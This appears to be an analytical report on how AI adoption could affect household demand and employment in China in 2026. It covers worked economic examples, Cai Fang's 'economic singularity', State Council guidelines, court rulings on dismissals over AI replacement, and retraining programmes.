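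Domestic figures for October were weaker still. AsiaOne's *China's economy falters as factory output, retail sales undershoot expectations* (2026) reports that industrial output rose 4.8% from a year earlier and retail sales only 0.4%. In the first ten months, fixed-asset investment fell 8.1% and property investment fell 21.6%. The fixed-asset series includes land purchases and isn't adjusted for prices, which helps explain how it can fall while investment as measured in GDP still adds to growth.

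Chinese consumer prices rose 0.7% in the year to October 2026 and producer prices rose 5.7%, according to Xinhua's *China's consumer prices maintain mild recovery in October* (2026), so China was not in deflation. Petrol added about 0.63 percentage points to consumer inflation. Storage devices, tablets, computers and phones, which demand from the AI industry had made more expensive, added another 0.26. Everything else subtracted about 0.2 points, because food became cheaper. The World Bank expects the boost from energy to be temporary. Consumer prices had risen by at most 0.2% a year between 2023 and 2025, so the economists are describing a condition that China has only just left and could easily return to.

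### Why firms would use AI to cut costs

Returns on investment fall when each additional yuan spent on factories, roads or housing adds less output than the one before. A manufacturer facing falling returns gains little from another production line, especially if it can't sell what it already makes, but AI can reduce the cost of making the same amount.

Some economists think widespread AI adoption could strengthen the whole economy. In *热AI，冷消费* (2026), Liu Chenjie (刘陈杰) uses a model to estimate how AI would affect potential growth, the pace at which an economy can expand without straining its capacity. In the baseline, potential growth slows to 4.2% by 2035. If AI spreads far enough and capital spending on it exceeds 2% of GDP, potential growth stays near 5.8%. If spending is below 2%, AI does little for productivity.

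A difference of 1.6 percentage points a year would be very large, and it depends on the model's assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and how much it raises productivity in each task. The estimate also covers only what China could produce, leaving out whether people would buy it. Liu is aware of this and warns that AI could widen the split between booming technology industries and struggling households if the government does not support workers.

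Cai Fang gives a different reason for optimism in *拥抱人工智能，必须投资于人* (July 2026). Much of China's earlier productivity growth came from people leaving farms for better-paid work in cities, and few are left to move. Cai thinks AI could replace this source of growth by helping firms find better uses for labour and capital with less costly trial and error. But the new growth cycle, Cai adds, must not be deflationary or combine strong supply with weak demand.

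The claim about thin margins is only partly true. Xinhua reports that profits at large industrial firms rose 15.5% in the first nine months of 2026, but the gains were uneven. By May, according to the World Bank, margins in oil and gas extraction had reached 33%, while companies closer to the consumer couldn't pass on their higher costs and their margins shrank. These companies have the strongest reason to cut staff to survive. Energy producers and makers of AI hardware may adopt AI too, but not because they are short of profit.

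A single company has little reason to worry about how its layoffs affect demand. *Welcome to August 16, 2026* (2026), an issue of the newsletter The Innermost Loop, summarises a model in which firms automate too much because each keeps its own savings but shares the loss of customers with other firms. For example, if a firm that makes 1% of all sales in the economy saves 80 through layoffs that reduce total demand by 20, it loses only 0.2 in sales. The layoffs make sense for the firm even if they leave firms as a group worse off.

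### A worked example

In an illustrative example, firms replace wages of 100 with AI that costs 20, so their profits rise by 80. The government borrows to pay the displaced workers 20 in benefits. The workers spend 70% of their income, close to the 2025 average of 68% for Chinese households. Output and prices do not change at first.

| Step | Change in domestic demand |
|---|---|
| Workers' income falls from 100 to 20, and they spend 70% less per unit of income lost | −56 |
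| Firms buy AI from domestic suppliers | +20 |
| Firms and their owners spend or invest 20% of the extra profit | +16 |
| Total | −20 |

Demand falls because income has moved from people who spend most of it to firms that spend little of it. Workers cut their spending by 56, and the AI purchase replaces 20 of that. Demand stays the same if firms and their owners spend or invest the remaining 36 out of their 80 in extra profit, or 45%. If they spend or invest more, the same layoffs would increase demand.

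In the economists' argument, pressure to cut costs determines how much pay firms replace with AI. The income loss of 80 depends on how long workers stay out of work and what benefits they receive. Households' spending habits determine how much of that loss becomes lost sales, which is 56 here. The table doesn't include the last step, in which firms respond to weak sales with more layoffs. That step determines whether the loss happens once or repeats.

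The outcome changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | First-round effect on demand | Share of extra profit needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | 45% |
| Workers receive no benefits | −34 | 62.5% |
| Half of the AI spending goes to foreign suppliers | −30 | 57.5% |
| Half of the workers find new jobs at the same pay | +8 | 10% |
| Firms pass half of their savings on as lower prices | 0 | 20% |

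The last row measures demand by the volume of goods and services because prices have fallen. The argument depends heavily on how quickly workers find new jobs, as the row on new jobs shows. If half of them soon earn as much as before, demand grows.

It is unclear how much of their extra profit Chinese firms spend at home, but the signs in 2026 were not encouraging. Industrial profits rose while fixed-asset investment fell. Property explains much of that fall, and the World Bank reports that high-tech investment still grew by 4.5% in the first five months. But it also notes that Chinese firms were expanding production abroad, where their spending does less for domestic demand.

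### From lost pay to lower spending

There is good evidence that layoffs can cause lasting income losses. Cai cites research on the United States by Louis Jacobson and colleagues, who found that long-serving workers who lost their jobs suffered large losses that began before they left and lasted for years. AI did not cause those job losses, but workers whose skills lose value because of AI might well fare no better.

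Whether AI would reduce workers' total income is less certain. Liu cites scenarios from economists at Anthropic, the American AI company. In the most extreme one, AI raises GDP by 32.4% by 2030 compared with an economy without it, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. If output without AI is 100, workers would receive 60. With AI, they would receive 45% of 132.4, which is also about 60. This would be an Engels' pause, with total wages standing still while capital owners' income rose from 40 to about 73. Demand would keep up with supply only if the owners spent or invested all of their additional income, so it could fall short even if nobody spent less than before.

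There is no sign so far that Chinese incomes are collapsing. Real income per person was still growing in 2026, and urban unemployment was 5.1% in October. The economists' argument is mostly a forecast, and weak consumption in 2026 has older causes.

Fear of layoffs could reduce spending sooner than layoffs do. Suppose the displaced workers in the example have colleagues who keep their jobs and together earn 900. If these colleagues raise their saving rate from 30% to 32%, they spend 18 less, and the total loss of demand nearly doubles, from 20 to 38. The rise in saving since the pandemic was slightly larger than this. Falling house prices and ordinary job insecurity can explain that rise without AI, but households that already save out of caution are likely to react strongly to news of layoffs.

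*The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis*, a Chinese scenario, challenges the idea that layoffs of office workers could drag down the whole economy. It adapts a fictional memorandum from 2028, published by the American firm Citrini Research in February 2026, that traced how AI might set off a chain of economic and social crises. Yao and Liu (2026), in *The Paradox of Productivity Reconstruction in the AI Era*, describe the debate the memorandum caused among investors and policymakers. In the Chinese version, white-collar incomes suffer but may be too small a part of the economy to cause a wider crisis. The scenario also notes that China never had a large subscription software industry, so AI has less of that business to destroy.

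That is a useful warning against applying an American scenario to China unchanged. But 272 million people in China, almost a fifth of the population, have a college education, according to the statistics bureau. Some are retired, and others don't work in offices. Those who do office work probably earn and spend more than the average worker, so they probably account for a larger share of demand than of the workforce.

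China's low consumption also limits the direct damage from a fall in household spending. Household spending is 40% of GDP, so a 1% fall directly removes 0.4% of demand, compared with almost 0.6% in the average high-income country.

### What could make up for the lost spending

Cheaper goods would leave every household with more money for other things. In the example, firms that pass on half of their savings charge 40 less, and their customers spend 28 of that elsewhere, which is enough to close the gap. Price competition makes such cuts fairly likely in China. *Qiushi* criticizes some regions for building up similar industries and some companies for competing mainly on cost and price. Companies with thin margins in crowded markets may have to pass much of their gain from AI on to customers, which weakens the fear that owners will keep all of it.

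The same price cuts can bring deflation. When an employer lowers prices and wages, a worker's household that owes 500,000 yuan still owes that amount, with less income to repay it. The debts of companies and local governments don't shrink either. Buyers may also delay large purchases if they expect prices to fall. Lower prices help most when incomes hold up and only some products get cheaper.

For now, AI has made several products more expensive. Storage devices cost 45.4% more in October 2026 than a year earlier, and computers 23% more. Bao reports the view that these supply bottlenecks are temporary and that AI will push prices down in the long run. This is plausible because data centres compete for chips and memory before most firms have used AI to reduce their costs. However, Chinese price data do not yet show AI lowering prices.

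Investment in AI also adds demand. Contracts for computing, data and network projects were worth 34.2% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *High-frequency data points to China's improving economic momentum in Q3* (2026). But Caixin Global's *China Must Look Beyond AI to Fix Its Deep Macroeconomic Flaws* (2026) estimates that AI contributes only about 0.3% to GDP, far less than the property slump takes away. A displaced worker may also earn less for many years after the burst of spending on building a data centre has ended.

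Exports have been a much larger support. The World Bank reports that they grew 15.5% in dollar terms in the first five months, and that high-tech goods grew nearly 31%. Foreign companies building AI systems bought much of this equipment. But their purchases don't replace the restaurant meals or furniture that a displaced worker in Chengdu stops buying, and China's exports of labour-intensive goods such as clothing and furniture stayed weak. Export income supports local services only when it reaches households, and highly automated factories pass on less of it as wages.

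Relying on exports also exposes China to other countries' decisions. Its current account surplus, roughly what it earns from trade and investment abroad minus what it pays out, was 3.8% of GDP in the first quarter. Trade partners may see cheap Chinese goods as a threat to their own workers. The European Union put extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars in 2024, and *Qiushi* cites protectionism as one reason China can no longer count on exports for growth. Imports rose even faster than exports in the first three quarters of 2026, which may ease the tension a little, but much of the increase came from more expensive commodities and components for export industries.

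Together, these effects suggest that AI added more to Chinese demand in 2026 than it took away. Exports and investment grew quickly, while job losses were too small to show up in national data. The balance could reverse once foreign companies finish building data centres and more Chinese employers use AI to save labour.

The government could replace the missing demand itself. In the example, raising benefits from 20 to 50 would turn the loss of 20 into a small gain. Cutting interest rates would help less because the central bank's policy rate was already 1.4%, household borrowing was shrinking, and banks' lending margins had fallen to a record low. The World Bank argues that the central government still has room to borrow and spend, although local governments have less.

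Officials might not act in time. AsiaOne quotes the Macquarie analysts Larry Hu and Yuxiao Zhang, who expect policymakers to keep doing "just enough to meet the growth target". In that case, the size of any stimulus in 2027 would depend on how much exports slow. Because the target is for total growth, the government could meet it through exports and data centres while household incomes weakened, and would then see little need to step in.

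### Would weaker sales lead to more layoffs?

The final step, in which a loss of demand becomes a cycle, has the least evidence behind it. Some repetition is normal, because when sales fall by 20, the people who would have earned that money also spend less. If they too spend 70% of their income, they cut spending by 14, the next group cuts 9.8, and so on, until the total loss levels off at about 67. Taxes, imports and lower saving would make it smaller.

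The cycle would continue indefinitely only if each round of lost sales led firms to replace at least as much in wages as the round before. In the example, replacing 100 in wages with AI eventually reduces sales across the economy by 67, so that loss would have to lead firms to replace at least another 100. If they replaced only 50 more, then 25, and so on, the cycle would fade out after replacing a total of 200 in wages and reducing sales by about 133, leaving demand much weaker.

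Weak sales can make firms either more or less likely to replace workers with AI. They give managers a reason to cut costs, and some of the layoffs reported in China involved both falling revenue and new AI tools. But a company with falling sales has less money to spend on reorganising its work, and unemployment holds down wages, which makes workers cheaper to keep. Liu notes that many businesses have been slow to adopt AI even where the models are capable enough. Cheap AI tools would remove part of the financial obstacle, because a firm that needs no new machinery can replace workers even when it is short of cash.

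The speed of the layoffs matters more than the logic of the cycle. Suppose wages are half of GDP and AI replaces 1% of them each year, roughly the pace if the 70 million jobs in Citi's estimate disappeared over ten years. Demand would fall directly by about 0.1% of GDP in the first year, or 0.3% with knock-on effects. Net exports contributed up to 1.4 percentage points of growth in the first three quarters of 2026, so they could easily mask losses of this size at first. If none of the displaced workers found other jobs, the direct loss would reach 1% of GDP after ten years. If the same layoffs happened in two years, the government would have very little time to respond.

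On this arithmetic, the economists are right that AI could worsen China's shortage of demand. But a self-sustaining collapse would happen only if AI displaced workers quickly, those workers were slow to find new jobs, profits went unspent and the government did not react, all at the same time.

### Cai Fang's "economic singularity"

In *防止出现人工智能的“经济奇点”* (2026), first published in *Beijing Daily* on 2 November, Cai Fang uses "economic singularity" to mean the point at which a disruption of this kind would overwhelm the economy. Cai takes the term from Steven Hill, an American writer who used it in criticising the insecure work that platforms such as Uber offer. Zhou Zhou's English account for the newsletter China Tech Bite, *The Economic Singularity* (2026), credits Cai with the concept.

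The better-known "technological singularity" is the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, which the American futurist Ray Kurzweil expects around 2045. Cai considers a technological turning point of this sort inevitable but the economic one only possible. Past a certain threshold, AI could replace so many jobs and make incomes so unequal that it would hold back growth through both supply and demand. Productivity might rise, but households would lack the income or confidence to buy what the economy produced.

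Cai traces the danger to how people acquire skills. Schools concentrate on calculation, analysis and other abilities in which AI competes with people and is improving quickly, while each additional year of traditional training adds less to human skill. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that many such tasks are easy for machines, but movement and social contact, which come naturally to people, are hard for them. If education doesn't change, AI will at some point outperform people in most of the skills they have studied. Cai calls this the "Moravec turning point" and warns that it could bring a sudden shock to employment.

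In *theorising AI's impact on China's employment future* (2026), the translated introduction to Cai's book, the same turning point separates two phases. In the first, more educated and skilled people replace those with less education and skill, so inequality grows but training still helps. In the second, AI can do nearly all jobs, and differences in human skill stop mattering. Cai already sees the first phase everywhere, along with early signs of the second.

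Even so, Cai writes that China has not yet seen a marked employment shock from AI. Job destruction has been rising for other reasons too. Cai estimates it by subtracting the net increase in urban employment from the number of new urban jobs in a year. Urban employment grew by 1.9 million in 2025. If employers created about 12 million new urban jobs that year, the size of the government's current target, some 10 million must have disappeared. This rough measure includes losses from the property slump and ordinary business failures, so it doesn't isolate the jobs AI destroyed.

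Cai expects employment to fall, stay low for a time and then recover, in a U-shaped curve. Cai argues that policy should shorten the low period and protect people who have to change jobs. Workers should learn to use AI now, then develop skills that complement it, and in the long run build careers in industries that help people live richer and more varied lives. Cai also wants productivity gains to reach households through jobs, higher wages and a fairer distribution of income, and thinks that with such measures China can avoid the economic singularity completely.

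The concept clearly explains why faster technology might not make people better off. But Cai does not say how high unemployment would have to rise, or how far labour's share of income would have to fall, for China to reach the threshold, so officials can't tell how close it is. The gradual losses in the worked example would also do harm long before any singularity.

### Ageing and the shrinking workforce

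Population ageing may encourage automation and limit demand for services, as the economists fear. But it also means that fewer people need work, so the economy can lose jobs without leaving as many people unemployed.

Firms appear to be automating quickly. China's output of industrial robots rose 29.1% in the first three quarters of 2026, though this includes robots for export. Cai doubts that labour shortages will shape technology as much as they used to, because AI relieves many kinds of shortage at once. If Cai is right, employers would adopt AI even when workers are plentiful, and ageing would explain only a small part of the job losses.

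Ageing has a mixed effect on demand for services. The World Bank expects it to make people save more as a precaution, because each older person will have fewer children to support them. Yet even as China's population aged, retail sales of services grew 4.9% in the first ten months of 2026, far faster than sales of goods.

Employment in services is less encouraging. The National Bureau of Statistics reports in *社会事业全面发展 民生福祉取得新进步* (2026) that the service sector's share of all jobs rose by 0.6 percentage points in 2025, to 49.4%. But total employment fell that year, and the figures imply that the number of service workers stayed at about 358 million.

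The same report gives some support to the hope that population ageing will offset job losses from AI. The number of people in work fell by about 9.4 million in 2025, while the average urban unemployment rate was only 5.2%, so many of those who left work must have retired or stopped looking for a job. The fall in employment was larger than a hypothetical loss of seven million jobs to AI that year.

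But the workers who left were not the ones AI threatens most. Rural employment fell by 11.25 million, while urban employment grew by 1.9 million. An older farmer who stops working does not free up an office job for a dismissed programmer or a new graduate in Shanghai. China still had 851 million people aged 16 to 59. Part of the fall in rural employment may reflect a lack of suitable work rather than a wish to retire.

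The evidence favours the economists' concern for the rest of the 2020s. Layoffs would mostly affect cities, where the number of people in work is still growing and millions of graduates arrive each year, and households are already saving more. The shrinking workforce should help more during the 2030s, as the large generation born in the 1960s and early 1970s retires from urban jobs as well. With fewer workers, automation could then help maintain output rather than threaten employment, provided that pensioners and workers have enough income to buy what is produced.

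## Slowing AI adoption and restricting dismissals

Keeping people in their current jobs would protect household spending before it fell and cost the government less than retraining or benefits. The General Office suggests several ways to do this in the October guidelines, and Chinese arbitrators and courts have ruled against companies that dismissed people because AI could do their work. But the guidelines impose almost no obligations on employers, and the rulings restrict only some of the ways a company can cut jobs.

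### What the guidelines require

The guidelines do not require employers to warn workers before AI takes over their jobs, as Yicai Global correctly reports, though English summaries differ on this point. In the full Chinese text on Phoenix, the verb "encourage" (鼓励) governs the whole sentence about employers. Officials are to encourage firms to explore an "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期), tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. The General Office uses a firmer verb in the thirteenth task, where officials are to "press" (督促) employers to respect workers' existing legal rights to pay, rest and safety.

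| Measure | Key wording | Practical force |
|---|---|---|
| AI first where labour is short or work is dangerous | "give priority" (优先) | Steers what officials promote |
| Prudence over the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries | "prudently" (稳慎), "as far as possible" (尽可能) | Officials should be careful, but have no limit to enforce |
| Buffer period, advance notice and help with new work | "encourage firms to explore" (鼓励企业探索) | Voluntary for firms |
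| Job-risk assessment where the state controls market entry | "carry out at the same time" (同步开展) | Officials should assess projects that could cause a large shock |
| Job-risk assessment in other fields | "in light of actual conditions" (结合实际) | Officials have wide discretion |

The legal commentator Zhang Ying (张颖, 2026) notes in *人工智能就业风险审查* that the guidelines create no new legal duty for companies and include no penalties, but that judges may take them into account. Zhang expects ministries and local governments to make job-risk assessment a requirement in practice within one or two years, and advises companies to start recording how each AI project affects jobs.

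A buffer period has no set length or rate of pay, as *Beijing News* (新京报, 2026) points out in *国务院部署应对AI替岗*. The newspaper describes a subtitle translator in Guangdong, surnamed Guo, whose employer gave all the translation and checking to AI. Guo negotiated one month to keep working and look for another job. The law already requires employers who dismiss someone on certain grounds to give 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay. A buffer period would improve on this only if it lasted longer or came with training and a realistic chance of another post.

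Some proposals are more demanding. Liu Qingfeng, founder of the AI company iFlytek, suggested a grace period of six to 12 months before layoffs, according to Stephen G.'s article *China on AI Job Loss* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. In September 2026, Jiangsu province told its officials to explore buffer periods and a minimum share of human work in labour-intensive industries. It has not announced the size of that share.

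Job-risk assessment has more of a track record. In 2024 the central authorities called on officials to assess the effect on jobs when approving major policies and projects. Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang, had assessed 13 projects by the end of November 2025. Developers there submit a self-assessment, the labour department reviews it, and outside experts can be called in. *Beijing News* reports that Tiantai suspended one project, a platform for managing electricity supply, partly because it would support too few local jobs.

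This shows that an assessment can stop a project. But the officials were asking how many jobs the project would bring to the county, which is easier than estimating how many jobs an AI system would destroy among its customers elsewhere. The General Office has not said which industries it means or what counts as a large shock.

### The Beijing and Hangzhou cases

The best-known disputes concerned Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law. It allows an employer to dismiss a worker if a "material change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides have tried and failed to agree on new terms. Under Article 87, an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes twice the normal severance pay.

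Liu, a map data collector, joined a Beijing technology company in July 2009. In early 2024 the company replaced manual collection with an AI-led automated system and closed Liu's department. It dismissed Liu that December, citing a material change. Liu won at arbitration, and two courts upheld the result, according to L&E Global's *Replacing Employees with AI is an Operational Decision* (2026). Stephen G. puts the compensation at 791,815 yuan.

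The arbitrators applied guidance that Beijing's High People's Court and arbitration commission had issued earlier in 2024. The guidance defines a material change as one that neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract, such as a natural disaster or a new law that forces a factory to close. According to *Beijing Daily* (北京日报), the arbitrators reasoned that the company had chosen AI in order to compete, so it couldn't pass this normal business risk on to Liu. Taylor Wessing (2026), an international law firm, adds that the company failed to prove it had consulted Liu about a new contract.

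Foreseeability is the most debatable part of this reasoning. In 2009 few employers could have predicted that AI would collect map data. The appeal court instead considered the general type of risk. It held that any company should expect markets and technology to change, even if it can't predict the particular invention.

In the Hangzhou case, a worker named Zhou joined a technology company in November 2022 and supervised the quality of a language model's answers for 25,000 yuan a month. In early 2025 the company offered Zhou a lower position at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract and offered Zhou 311,695 yuan, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Zhou learned only during arbitration that the company believed AI could do the checking.

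Zhou won at arbitration and in two courts. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case in April 2026, found no material change and no proof that the contract had become impossible to perform. It also found the pay cut too large for the new post to be a reasonable offer. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports an award of more than 260,000 yuan, but published accounts do not make clear whether this was in addition to the company's offer.

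The presiding judge, Shi Guoqiang, said the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper. The court also noted that the company's grounds did not include "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties", as Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports. A company in real financial trouble might therefore have a better defence, and such companies have some of the strongest reasons to cut staff.

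### What the rulings leave open

*The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) compares the publication of Liu's dispute as a "model case" with the American doctrine of precedent. The comparison goes too far, because the case doesn't oblige a judge in Guangdong to reach the same result. Beijing's labour bureau published it, and the definition of material change came from guidance that applies only in Beijing. Still, Stephen G. cites a local lawyer who expects arbitrators in the city to refer to the case and thinks it could influence other provinces.

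A judge in Guangzhou has left room for a different result. Wei, a graphic designer, lost a job that the employer said AI could do. The courts found for Wei, partly because the company still needed designers and had not shown that it offered any training. But Chen Shiyuan, the judge who handled the case, told *Workers' Daily* (工人日报) that one can't generalise about whether replacement by AI is a material change. It depends on whether the technology's effect on the particular industry and post was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. As AI improves, more employers may try to prove that its effect meets this test.

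Procedure also matters, as a ruling reported in November 2026 by the Yantai news site 水母网 shows. Kang, a cashier, had worked for a company since 2015 when it abolished the post because of a new automated finance system. The company judged Kang unsuitable for its other vacancies before holding talks with Kang, and during the talks it said it would not pursue a transfer. Its own trade union objected to the dismissal. The court awarded Kang a further 78,000 yuan. It also found too little evidence that the new system had made the post unnecessary. An employer with better records and a genuine offer of other work would have been harder to fault.

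Companies also have lawful alternatives. Taylor Wessing lists termination by mutual agreement and, under Article 41, collective redundancies after a major technological innovation. Article 41 generally applies to cuts of at least 20 people or 10% of the workforce, and it requires the employer to consult the union or the whole staff and report to the labour authorities. An employer that replaces 30 people with AI may therefore have a clearer legal route than one that replaces a single cashier, though it also attracts more official attention.

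The financial deterrent is modest. Wei's employer had already paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and about 8,000 yuan, one month's wages, in place of notice. Losing in court cost it roughly another 35,000 yuan, or a little over four months of Wei's pay. If AI could do the work, the company would recover that sum within months. Employers who lose must pay double severance under Article 87, which some internet users quoted by Stephen G. overlook when they argue that employers risk only the severance they owed anyway. But many workers never claim the doubled amount because arbitration is tedious and they fear that a record of it will put off future employers.

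Even a worker who wins may not find similar work. Zhang Ying reports that Zhou had not found a comparable job more than a year later.

### Shrinking without dismissals

None of the 12 key points in the Sinification survey mentions these rulings. The argument that companies can get round them comes mainly from Zhang Ying and foreign analysts. Zhang notes that judges examine the reason an employer gives for a dismissal. An employer that cites poor performance or a reorganisation, and follows the correct procedure, may win where one that cites AI would lose. The rulings may therefore lead companies to disclose less about how AI affects their staff.

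Many companies won't need to give a reason for dismissals because they can adjust their workforce in other ways. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, told *Beijing News* that AI mostly replaces individual tasks for now and that firms may adjust by freezing recruitment. Stephen G. lists short-term contracts and agency labour as other methods.

An imaginary company has 100 people answering customers' questions, 80 employed directly and 20 hired through an outsourcing firm. With new AI tools, 60 people can handle the same number of questions.

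| What the company does within a year | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Ends its agreement with the outsourcing firm | 80 |
| Leaves 12 posts vacant when employees resign or retire | 68 |
| Lets five employees' first fixed-term contracts expire | 63 |
| Pays three employees to leave by mutual agreement | 60 |

The team has shrunk by 40%, but the company has not dismissed anyone because of AI. The outsourced workers have no employment contract with the company, and if the outsourcing firm dismisses them, it can cite the loss of a client. The 12 people who resigned or retired have not been harmed, but their jobs will never be advertised, so 12 other people, perhaps including new graduates, will not be hired.

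If each person cost 8,000 yuan a month, the company would save 320,000 yuan a month before paying for the AI. Severance in China is normally one month's pay for each year of service. If the eight employees whose contracts ended had each worked there for three years, they would receive 192,000 yuan in total, which is less than the company would save in three weeks.

A buffer period would help these eight employees, and the outsourced workers if the company chose to include them, but not the applicants. The official survey of AI's effect on employment will miss most of the change if it counts only dismissals. Jiangsu's plan to monitor industrial electricity use and wage payments might detect more of it in manufacturing, because a factory whose wage bill fell while its electricity use held steady would stand out even if it reported no layoffs.

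### Competition and adoption targets

Farquharson reports that the surveyed economists focus on the pressure on companies to cut costs, which could complicate any effort to protect jobs. In the example, keeping the 40 people for three more months would cost 960,000 yuan. A competitor that gave no buffer period could use that money to lower its prices, so a voluntary scheme puts employers that take part at a disadvantage.

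A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage within China. Lü Guoquan, an official at the national trade union federation, has pointed to rules in other countries that bar companies from replacing more than 30% of the workers in one type of post. In the example, such a limit would keep 70 people in work instead of 60 if it covered vacant posts and outsourced workers. If it covered only dismissals, it would not affect the company.

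Employers may also comply only for as long as they have to. Stephen G. cites research from 2023 in which companies that received government subsidies increased employment at first but reversed the gains a year later. One internet user described a company that had to recruit hundreds of graduates it didn't need, most of whom had left or lost their jobs within a year.

Local governments would have to enforce any such rule while promoting AI. Chongqing's AI+ action plan of December 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and above 80% by 2027. In July 2026, the city's government (重庆市人民政府) added a target of more than 90% by 2030. Two days before the October guidelines, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for full implementation of AI+, according to 每经网. Officials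 can measure progress on adoption against numerical targets with deadlines, but they have no such targets for prudence in labour-intensive industries.

Local officials faced this conflict before AI. Stephen G. draws on the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who argued that China expects local officials both to attract business and to enforce labour laws that businesses may find costly. Officials whose budgets depend on local companies have reason to be lenient.

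The authorities have still acted when the threat to jobs was visible. Scanlon reports that they stopped approving new vehicles for several months after taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless taxis in 2024. An industry representative also told Scanlon that the delivery company Meituan had limited its driverless vehicles because the government wanted to protect couriers. This account rests on one unnamed source, but it fits the pattern. Translators who work from home and lose their clients one by one are unlikely to get the same protection as drivers and couriers, who are numerous and can protest together.

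### The value and cost of delay

The main argument for delay is that it gives workers time to retrain. Liang Zheng, who directs an AI governance centre at Tsinghua University, told *Beijing News* that companies should train workers while they introduce AI, so that as many as possible can change jobs without leaving the company. Retraining helps only if there are jobs to move to. JD.com, the online retailer, plans to train 700,000 manual workers, but Zhang Ying reports that robot maintenance is likely to employ only about 10,000 of them.

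Delay can help even without training, because some people leave their jobs every year. If 15% of the 100 people in the example left each year and the company replaced none of them, the team would shrink to 61 in three years. Almost the whole reduction would then happen without dismissals. With only 5% leaving each year, which is more likely when other work is scarce, 86 would remain. In both cases applicants lose out because the company isn't hiring, so slower adoption protects current employees much better than it protects graduates.

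The opposite objection is that protecting jobs sacrifices productivity, because holding AI back would postpone the revival that several of the surveyed economists hope for. Scanlon, a foreign analyst, expects concern about employment to slow the spread of AI and suspects that China may be less able to accept disruption than many in Washington assume.

The size of the loss depends on what the workers would otherwise do. If the 40 people in the example would soon find useful work elsewhere, keeping them in their jobs deprives the economy of what they could produce. If they would be unemployed, the economy loses much less, because the same customers get their answers either way. The company still pays for labour it doesn't need, but the wages support spending at other businesses. The loss from delay is therefore smallest in the conditions that worry the economists, when demand is weak and new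 jobs are slow to appear, and it grows as the labour market recovers.

This calculation leaves out what companies learn by using AI. An exporter that waits three years may lose customers to foreign competitors and then have to cut more jobs than it saved. In some industries, though, delaying adoption would change little for now. Stephen G. mentions a Chinese clothing manufacturer whose automated production line sits unused because it costs too much to start up, while experienced workers make better clothes.

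Officials would need to distinguish between such cases and adjust as wages and technology change. The General Office gives them no criteria for doing so, and no date or employment level at which to stop slowing AI adoption.

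## Retraining and who would pay for it

The government's main answer to AI job losses is to train people for other work. Farquharson notes that state media promote this as "lifelong learning". Li Jia (李嘉, 2026) makes a reasonable case for it in *保岗位还是保工人*, a column for Caixin that argues for a "flexible but secure" labour market, where jobs can change with technology but workers keep their basic protection and get help to find the next job quickly. Many of the surveyed economists are unsure whether China has the money or the institutions to provide that help.

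### What the government offers

In the October guidelines, the General Office asks universities and vocational schools to offer more AI "micro-majors", short sets of courses that students take alongside their main subject. Company engineers are to teach some classes. Besides the local courses for graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed, public websites are to carry more free AI courses for everyone else. Officials are to write standards for new AI occupations, so that people can earn certificates in them.

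Much of this was already under way. On 10 October, labour ministry spokesman Li Zhong described a campaign to teach all workers the basics of AI and train some as digital engineers, according to 中国组织人事报 in *人社部：开展人工智能技术技能人人学行动* (2026). In April, 64 technical schools in Jiangsu added 157 programmes, about 42% of them related to AI, Xinhua reports in *三个“新”传递职业技能升级信号* (2026).

Expanding so fast is risky because a student who starts a three-year programme in 2026 will look for work in 2029. In November, five government departments told technical schools to close programmes whose occupations have disappeared, according to 科技日报's *五部门印发意见* (2026). Closing them limits the harm to later students but not to those already enrolled.

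### Shanghai's 40-hour course

In March 2026, Shanghai's labour bureau, 上海市人力资源和社会保障局 (2026), announced that year's training for "AI ambassadors" (人工智能推介官), a short course meant to improve general AI skills. The course lasts 40 class hours, about one working week, and up to half of it can be online. A separate technical standard covers the detailed content, and trainees take an exam at the end. The bureau wants 50,000 people to earn the certificate in 2026.

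Districts can offer the course to unemployed people, flexible workers and others of working age who are not on the employment register, as well as to students in the city. Everyone except the students apparently needs Shanghai household registration. If so, migrants from other provinces would have to join through an employer or another city scheme with its own rules, even though migrant workers are among the groups the General Office wants to reach.

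The bureau does not name a subsidy in the announcement. The rates for two of the three types of course come from the city's existing training rules, and districts must provide any other funding they consider necessary.

People can also get the certificate without taking the course by finishing in the top half of an approved workplace skills contest, though they should make up no more than 30% of a district's certificate holders. The contest questions are supposed to be harder than the course exam. Districts receive targets for the number of certificates and survey how satisfied trainees and their employers are, but the bureau does not ask them to report how many trainees found work.

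A week of training could help an accountant use AI in a job that still exists, but it is unlikely to prepare a dismissed translator to work as an engineer.

### Are there jobs to train for?

Retraining helps displaced workers only if someone funds the course, there are vacancies they can qualify for, employers trust the certificate, and the new jobs pay enough. Suppose 100 displaced workers enrol at 4,000 yuan each and 80 pass. If employers hire half of those who pass, and three-quarters of the new jobs pay enough, the course has worked for 30 people at a cost of about 13,300 yuan each. The cost per success is higher if some of the 30 would have found similar jobs anyway.

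Officials argue that vacancies are plentiful. The *Economic Daily* commentary *锻造高素质技能人才队伍* (2026) cites an estimate that China was short of more than 10 million highly skilled workers in the digital economy and smart manufacturing in 2025. Labour minister Wang Xiaoping wrote in *以高质量职业技能培训破解结构性就业矛盾* (2026) that skilled jobs in key fields have long had more than two openings per applicant. In *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026), Qiu Chaoyi of *People's Daily* puts the figure for AI specialists at 3.5.

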